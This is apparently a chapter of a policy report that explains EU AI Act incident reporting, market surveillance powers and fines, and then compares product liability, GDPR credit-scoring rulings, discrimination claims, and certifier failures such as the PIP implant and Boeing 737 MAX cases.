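| Software company | A serious incident (Article 73) | Report to the authority in the country where it happened; investigate | 15 days after becoming aware, at the latest |
| Authority | It receives the report | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |

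If the chain tells the software company the same day, the company has until 16 March to report. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement includes the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three EU countries at once. If the chain uses the tool in three countries, the report might be due by 3 March. The company may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

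The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the deployer's duty to inform the provider of a serious incident "immediately" as meaning within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer has to take over the provider's reporting duties. The Act called for this guidance by August 2025, but it still appears to be a draft.

The software company must correct the tool quickly, but a correction can destroy evidence. Article 73 therefore requires the company to inform the authorities before it alters the tool during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates and overwritten training data among the changes to consider. Since the company retrains this tool every month, it would be wise to save a copy of the faulty version before the next retraining.

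Some systems change without anyone issuing an update. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) discuss agents that screen résumés, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails, and that may adapt their behaviour as they work. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. With such an agent, the company might be unable to tell the authority when the discrimination began.

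### Would unmeasured discrimination ever be reported?

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The ranking tool's failure could fall only under the last of these. EU employment law bans age discrimination, but employers can justify some unequal treatment based on age if they have a legitimate aim and use proportionate means. The company could argue that there is no breach to report until a court rejects such a justification.

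The draft guidance would further limit which breaches must be reported, to those that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale", a condition not in the Act's definition. The Commission reasons that authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples include a hiring system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender. They do not mention age, but nothing suggests the list is complete.

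The draft also does not define "large scale". Wrongly rejecting 200 older people at one chain may qualify, but if the tool wrongly rejects five at each of forty small employers, each employer may see nothing reportable even though the total harm is the same. Only the software company could combine the figures, and only if its customers send them.

The draft also excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors. The provider might rely on this exclusion if the tool discriminated only after the chain had entered its own details, as in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. The defence would be weak, because entering a job description is part of the tool's normal use.

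Discrimination that nobody has measured can still be a serious incident, because the definition depends on the breach and its effects. But the reporting deadline starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if neither of them measures discrimination, they have nothing to report. A provider that fails to monitor its system violates Article 72, which gives an authority grounds to act, but the authority would first need a reason to investigate.

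Thorough testing before sale can make a later incident report more likely. The draft treats a system as malfunctioning if it fails to maintain the performance stated in its technical documentation, so shortlisting rates by age can be checked against that documentation only if the company recorded them there. Incident reporting will probably work better for sudden failures than for steady discrimination. A rule that large employers compare selection rates once a year would catch much of the discrimination that incident reporting misses, at modest cost. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows EU countries to pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does, though it is less clear that this covers people who have only applied for a job.

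### What authorities can demand and order

After receiving a report, the market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation and the training and test data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and its other checks were insufficient. It must also alert the public bodies that enforce discrimination law. These bodies can obtain the documents through the authority and, if those are insufficient, ask it to organise tests of the tool.

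If the software company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office instead. The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office enter business premises, question staff and seal records. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs it.

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure for removing a dangerous system. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must check it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also applies to existing customers. For software that runs on the company's own servers, a recall could simply mean switching it off.

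The correction must cover every affected copy in the EU, but each employer uses its own job descriptions and cut-off. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether two installations count as the same system. The software company could therefore argue that the fault is limited to this one chain.

If the company misses the deadline, the authority itself must restrict the tool or remove it from the national market. It then notifies the Commission and the other countries and gives the cause of the failure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* lists a shortcoming in a harmonised standard as one possible cause. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified under the Act and the other countries must act too. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide under Article 81 whether the measure must extend to the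 whole EU or end.

Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly claimed an exemption from the high-risk class. The authority can reclassify the system, order the provider to comply, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Perhaps the software company tested properly for age bias, and the problem arose only with this chain's job descriptions. The authority can still order the company to remove the risk and set the deadline, and the Commission reviews the order. This power makes the law less predictable for a careful company, because the authority has no fixed limit on bias or error to apply.

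### Fines

Article 99 caps the fine for breaching most provider or deployer duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information, and €35 million or 7% for using AI in a way the Act bans. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts applies. The 2026 regulation extended this rule to "small mid-caps", except for banned uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and, in most cases, no more than €150 million in turnover.

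A supermarket chain with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million, while a small software company with a turnover of €20 million could face at most €600,000. If the software company had a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most €60,000. Yet the software company decides, through its instructions, what customers should measure.

The €15 million cap on fines applies to breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 27, which covers fundamental rights impact assessments. The penalty for skipping an assessment therefore depends mostly on national law.

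### Which powers apply now

The duties in Articles 20 and 25 to 27, like the assessment before sale, do not apply until 2027 or 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, because the 2026 regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72 to 86. But the regulation did postpone Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, so providers seem to have nothing to report until that article applies.

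Authorities can receive complaints, order systems off the market and impose fines under the rules already in force. These include the ban on most software that infers employees' emotions and, since 2 December 2026, a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people without their consent. No authority can yet use the Act to penalise anyone over a hiring tool that fails the high-risk requirements.

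The exemption for systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers, so a chain using such a tool in 2029 would have no duties under Article 26.

### What the rejected applicant gets

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer and does not entitle a rejected applicant to a ruling on her case. She may also struggle to show grounds, because her only evidence is the rejection.

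Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation from the chain. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The chain must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. It might truthfully reply that the tool ranked her 412th for lack of recent experience and that the manager interviewed the top 100. This could help her challenge a factual mistake, but she would not learn from it that the tool shortlists older people half as often as younger ones.

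The authority may order the company to fix the tool, and the chain may have to stop using it. Neither step gives her the job or a new interview. The Act also gives her no right to compensation, so she would have to seek it under other laws.

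## European compensation law: who pays for a defective or unfair AI system

A rejected job applicant and a patient harmed by faulty software must seek compensation under different EU laws. The patient can use product liability law, which makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay without proof that it was careless. The EU has revised this law to cover software, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. They do not compensate people for discrimination alone or financial loss alone. The applicant therefore has to rely on data protection and equality law, as does someone who is refused a loan because of a faulty credit score.

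### How software became a product

The EU's first product liability law dates from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this by including software in its definition of a product. Its preamble adds that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

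As first published, the new directive covered products marketed after 9 December and the old one covered those marketed before 9 December, so neither covered a product that went on sale that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by moving the new directive's date to 8 December. Older products stay under the old law, but a substantially modified product counts as new under the preamble, so a big enough update would probably bring an old program under the new rules.

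The directive does not treat information as a product, so nobody can use it to sue over a bad medical e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is information or a software defect. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, liability for its defects falls on the company rather than the volunteers who wrote it.

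### Whom an injured patient can sue

Suppose that in 2027 an American company starts selling EU hospitals a program that searches breast scans for tumours. In women with dense breast tissue, it finds 90% of tumours until an update in January 2028 lowers the figure to 70%. In March, the program clears a patient's scan and the hospital relies on the result. A year later, doctors find that she has a tumour that has spread. She can claim for her injury, treatment costs and lost income, and for pain and suffering where national law allows it.

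The directive determines whom she can sue:

1. She can sue the American company as manufacturer. If a component was defective, such as an image-recognition model that the company licensed, she can also sue the component's maker, and claim the full amount from either.
2. Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.
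3. If there is no importer or representative, she can sue a company that stores and ships the product, which will rarely exist for software.
4. If she cannot identify any of these in the EU, she can ask the distributor. A distributor that fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month becomes liable itself.

The hospital is not on this list because it only used the program. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the program itself or substantially modified it outside the company's control. She might still sue the hospital for negligence under national law if a radiologist should have seen the tumour. The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the American company owes her.

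### When an error is a defect

She has to prove that the program was defective, but not that the company was careless. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, and a single missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because the program missed one in ten even before the update.

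The court has to consider the program's instructions, its foreseeable use, the safety rules that apply to it and, if its purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it. A warning that the program sometimes misses tumours would not by itself make a defective program safe.

The drop from 90% to 70% looks like her best argument, but she would also need to show that patients were entitled to expect 90%, perhaps because the instructions still gave that figure. Under Article 7(3), a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists, whether it came earlier or later.

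For systems that change after sale, the court can look beyond the day of sale to the moment the product left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for most commercial AI is as long as anyone uses the product. The court must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

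### Getting the evidence

The test results that would show the drop are in the company's files. Under Article 9, she can obtain them only after she has sued and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. A radiologist's opinion that the tumour was visible in March, together with the hospital's record that the program cleared the scan, might be enough.

The court then orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as a million lines of log files. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the hospital holds the logs and she has not sued it, she has to rely on national procedural law to get them.

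Article 10 then eases her burden of proof through several presumptions, all of which the company may rebut.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect |
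| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A missed tumour is hardly one, since good software misses some too. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove is more useful to the claimant, and the preamble mentions machine learning as a reason for applying it. She would not have to explain how the AI system works or how its workings make the case hard to prove.

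Suppose the documents reveal the drop and the court accepts that the updated program is defective. Of every 100 such tumours, the old version would have missed 10 and the new one misses 30. If the new version misses everything the old one did, there is a two-in-three chance that the update caused any particular miss. That might not be enough to prove causation in a country whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability. Article 10 lets her avoid this problem. The court presumes the causal link because a late diagnosis is typical of a program that overlooks tumours.

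The company could rebut the presumption by running the old version on her scan and showing that it misses the tumour too, but only if it has kept a copy of that version.

### What the postponed AI Act duties cost victims

The presumption based on a breach of safety requirements connects compensation law to the AI Act. If the Act's high-risk duties applied to the program, the patient might show that its training data included too few scans of dense tissue, and the court would presume a defect. The preamble gives another example, a product without the logging that the law requires. But in March 2028 these duties do not yet bind makers of medical AI, so they cannot trigger the presumption for anyone.

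She can instead rely on the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies and requires software to perform reliably in its intended use. Toys and lifts also have their own safety laws. The postponement harms victims more where no such law exists. For example, the AI Act lists software that ranks emergency calls by urgency as high-risk, and such software could injure someone by delaying an ambulance. Until the Act's duties start, the victim may have no mandatory safety requirement to cite.

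The gap will last longer for systems already on the market by then, because the Act generally exempts them.

Victims also lose evidence because the AI Act does not yet require companies to record how accurate their systems are for different groups of people. Until it does, a company may never have measured detection in dense tissue, and Article 9 covers only evidence the company already has. The preamble lets a court order the company to compile or classify that evidence, which falls well short of ordering new tests.

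Even after the duties apply, some breaches will not help a victim's claim. The breached requirement must protect against the kind of harm the victim suffered, so failing to register a system in the EU database probably would not count.

### Whether an assessment protects the maker

If a notified body had certified the program and the company had followed every rule, the patient could still win. A product that has all the safety the law requires may still lack the safety that people are entitled to expect. Compliance is a defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. Harmonised standards would rarely meet that condition, since companies may choose other ways to comply. (Patients have sometimes sued the certifier as well, as they did over defective breast implants, but under other laws.)

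An assessment can still help a company in court. A company that met its safety requirements avoids the presumption that comes from breaching them, and its test reports may rebut the others. The reports can also be used against the company. If it had recorded the weaker detection in dense tissue and decided to accept it, the patient's lawyer would ask for evidence of that decision. This risk might tempt a company to test less, but it would then have little evidence to rebut a presumption of defect.

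The company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only with the January update, after the sale. Article 11 excludes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. The company's contract with the hospital cannot limit its liability to the patient either.

Another defence, for development risks, applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This means the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, whatever the company knew. AI companies will probably try this defence because they often can't explain why a model fails. It seems weak where ordinary testing would have revealed the failure, as testing on scans of dense tissue would have done here.

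Time limits also protect the company. The patient has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. An update does not restart the ten years unless it substantially modifies the product. Someone injured in 2036 by a minor update to a program first sold in 2027 could therefore have only months to sue.

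### Twenty-seven national versions

The Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing it. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

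According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only in late October, and there was still no government bill on 4 December.

If a country is late putting the directive into national law, the patient can't normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but she might have to argue again about whether software is a product. She could also seek damages from the state for its delay, but that would require another lawsuit.

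Countries may make their laws stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows them to, as it does for the development risk defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that are keeping the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland leaves it out.

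Other differences may conflict with the directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the presumption for claimants who face "excessive difficulties". A patient might therefore find her case easier to prove in Stockholm than in Berlin. The European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the Commission for guidance on interpreting the presumptions.

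The drafts also differ on disclosure. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to produce new documents that organise its existing information, while Finland's would not require new material or let courts enforce disclosure with fines.

### When a credit score wrongly costs someone a loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency's program has attributed to her the unpaid debts of someone with the same name, so it gives her a low score and the bank turns her down. She borrows the money elsewhere for a year at 14% instead of 6%, which costs her an extra €800.

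The new directive does not help her. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Under the preamble, economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. She might have a claim if the refusal caused medically recognised psychological harm, but she would have to show that the score was unsafe as well as wrong. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

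The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is more useful to her. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Credit agencies used to argue that this ban didn't apply to them because they only calculate scores and the bank decides.

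*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling after Germany's largest credit agency, arose after a lender received a poor SCHUFA score for a loan applicant and refused the loan. SCHUFA would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the agency, and not just the lender, must then comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

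The ruling closed a gap, because the bank often doesn't know how the agency calculates a score. But the ruling may not cover a bank that gives real weight to other evidence. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorises credit scoring.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the CJEU held that the credit agency had to explain to her, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

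Such an explanation could help the borrower win compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. The CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone is not enough, so she must also prove damage and a causal link. Recording someone else's debts as hers would breach the duty to keep data accurate, and the €800 is damage. If the agency has to tell her what her score would have been without those debts, she can compare it with the bank's threshold and show that she lost the loan because of the error. The agency then avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

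Her case would be much harder if every fact about her were correct but the program had predicted badly. She would have to find another breach, such as an automated decision without a legal basis, and show that a lawful decision would have been in her favour.

### Discrimination claims

People can get compensation under equality law even when a system uses accurate data. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on ethnicity and sex in services such as lending, but they prohibit discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment. The older applicants whom the supermarket's ranking tool marked down can therefore rely on EU law, while an older borrower depends on national law. The directives also cover disparate impact, which they call indirect discrimination.

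A claimant must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer or lender must then prove that it did not discriminate. This rule resembles the presumptions in the new product directive, but discrimination law has no matching duty to disclose evidence. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant asked a German company whom it had hired instead. The CJEU held that she had no right to know, though a court could count the company's refusal to reveal anything as evidence against it. The supermarket's applicant can get her own data under the GDPR, but she needs the other applicants' shortlisting rates as evidence.

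A rejected applicant who wins a discrimination claim may receive little compensation. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a sex discrimination case, the CJEU let Germany cap compensation at three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, which describes most applicants for any vacancy. The claim is normally against the employer. National law would determine whether the applicant could sue the maker of the hiring tool, as American applicants are attempting in *Mobley v. Workday*.

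### The AI liability law that the EU dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased claims under national law against anyone whose fault caused harm through AI. Courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, would have presumed causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have simplified. A revised version in July 2024 placed more responsibility on deployers, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

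The borrower could have used this law too. She would have had to prove that the credit agency was careless in matching debts to people, but the court might then have presumed that the carelessness caused her low score. For high-risk systems, the presumption depended largely on breaches of AI Act duties, so postponing those duties would have weakened this law as well.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal later that year, despite resistance from some lawmakers and member states (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

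Supporters of the withdrawal saw it as a way to reduce the regulatory burden and attract investment. The law firm Reed Smith argued that ordinary civil liability and the new product directive should suffice. That argument is reasonable in the patient's case, because the proposal would have added little to her claim against the manufacturer. It is less convincing for the borrower and the job applicant, since the product directive excludes their losses.

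Axel Voss, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called its withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He also warned of a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", according to Wiggin, another law firm.

Parliament returned to the question in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

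Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home. The new product directive already covers injuries of that kind. A revived liability law would make more difference to people who lose a loan or a job, especially if it gave them access to evidence about how the system treated other people.

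## When the certifier fails: breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

The notified bodies that assess AI will work much like those that already assess medical devices. The best-known failure of the medical device system involved breast implants. From October 2002, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland kept certifying PIP until French health inspectors discovered the switch in March 2010. *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, a French medical newspaper, reports that about 30,000 women in France had the implants and more than 18,000 had them removed.

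### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

TÜV audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and handling complaints. In 2004 it also reviewed the design documents, which specified a gel from a supplier called NuSil. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says the certifier's role is to verify procedures, "not to test the final products". Between 1997 and 2010, TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times without reporting a breach of the rules.

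PIP's employees hid the industrial gel when they knew an audit was coming and deleted its purchase from the company's computer records, but they left the records of NuSil gel intact. According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department but did not act on the mismatch. A surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, and a call to NuSil would have confirmed that the implants contained something else.

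TÜV argued that matching PIP's gel purchases to its products was difficult, because PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant and might have had gel in stock. It said the check would have made sense only if the auditors already suspected something. This defence would be convincing if PIP had bought a little less gel than it needed, but it is much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none. TÜV also argued that up to 2007 PIP's implants ruptured no more often than its competitors'. The criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud.

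### Whether the patients could sue the certifier

PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection. Its insurance covered at most €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal study. The policy also excluded harm outside French territory. Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* that the CJEU did not find this limit to be unlawful discrimination. Many patients therefore sued TÜV, which still had money.

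Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the CJEU held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. The directive then in force allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The CJEU also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law.

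Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017 because the lower courts had found no warning signs that TÜV should have acted on. German law sometimes lets outsiders sue over a contract meant to protect them, but in a later case the court held that the contract between PIP and TÜV did not qualify (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020). Patients could still argue that TÜV had breached a law meant to protect them.

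In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In a case with more claimants, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) found TÜV liable and admitted 13,456 claims. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000, or about €40 million in total.

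In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties, because the missing gel purchases were an obvious warning sign. But it quashed the award of damages. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. An appeal court in Lyon had to reassess the damages. Women who received their implants before TÜV could have noticed the fraud may have no claim against the company.

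According to a companion ruling from the same day, the auditors showed poor judgement as well as inattention. They recorded large and repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down, recommended keeping the certificate and grew closer to PIP over time. The court also held that women outside the EU could claim, and that anxiety about the implants counted as harm.

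### What EU device law changed

The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made several optional checks mandatory. A notified body must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. For the highest-risk devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

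A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to their size and the risk. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body.

### How Boeing's staff certified the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. They were supposed to judge the aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing chose and paid them. The FAA delegates such work because it has too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft itself.

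Both crashes involved software called MCAS. The MAX's engines are larger than those on older 737s and mounted further forward, which tends to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

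Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also stopped using a measurement of the forces on the aircraft as a second condition for activation, so a single faulty sensor could trigger the system.

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic event, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing justified the lower grade by assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found in September 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms that a faulty sensor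 sets off. The crews in both crashes faced several of these alarms at once.

### What the reviews found

The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (September 2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The report also cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA perceived undue pressure.

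The FAA had some of the relevant facts but did not put them together. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's test pilots knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, and the training officials let the company leave it out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation authorities had similarly found in October 2019 that information about MCAS reached separate groups in fragments, so nobody at the FAA could easily see how dangerous the whole system had become.

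Delegation therefore failed in two ways. Boeing's employees had reasons not to report bad news, and the FAA knew too little to notice what was missing. A fully independent regulator with the same incomplete documents might also have approved the aircraft.

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to certify its designs.
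- Managers face penalties for interfering with those employees.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates decisions about critical design features.

The law also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing. In February 2024 the panel found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, because managers could still influence their pay and who was laid off first.

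The victims' families could sue Boeing, which had enough money to pay them. Suing the FAA is far harder. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the government over how thoroughly its officials chose to check an aircraft before certifying it.

### Changing who pays the auditor

In Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat, plants stopped choosing and paying their own auditors, and technicians rechecked the auditors' results. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Gujarat already required auditors to get a new licence every two years and leave a plant after three, and they could lose their licence for false reports. Yet under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles from boilers, while technicians who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of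 the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The EU's three-year limit on lead auditors may therefore achieve little by itself.

Low fees were part of the problem. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although auditing a typical textile plant properly would have cost around 40,000. Auditors in the experiment received 45,000. In the second year, the more accurate half received 52,500 and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. Reported pollution jumped as soon as this bonus began, which suggests paying for accuracy helped. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers introduced the bonus for all the auditors in the experiment at once.

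Actual pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the owner of a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate audits of AI systems would probably also do little to reduce smaller violations if the authorities acted only on the worst results.

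The state's pollution regulator later adopted much of the scheme. Random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks began in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study.

### What this implies for AI assessors

| | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who checks the assessor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | PIP | PIP | National authorities, which missed the fraud for years |
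| 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, with incomplete information |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A common pool | Technicians, who repeat a fifth of the readings |
| AI Act, outside assessment | Usually the provider | The provider | A national authority |
| AI Act, self-assessment | The provider | The provider | Nobody before sale |

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body must not help design, sell or use the systems it assesses, or advise on them. These rules would prohibit Boeing's arrangement but not PIP's. TÜV owned no part of PIP and did not design its implants, but PIP was a paying client and the auditors grew close to it. Developers of frontier models who commission outside tests can also choose their testers.

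Article 43 normally lets the provider choose any notified body, so a provider that expects trouble can look for a lenient one, as polluters in Gujarat could. The Commission assigns the notified body only for certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Assigning the body for every outside assessment, and paying its fees from a common fund, would bring the AI Act much closer to the Gujarat scheme. Assignment could be slow while few notified bodies exist, and the authority would have to match each system with a body that understands it.

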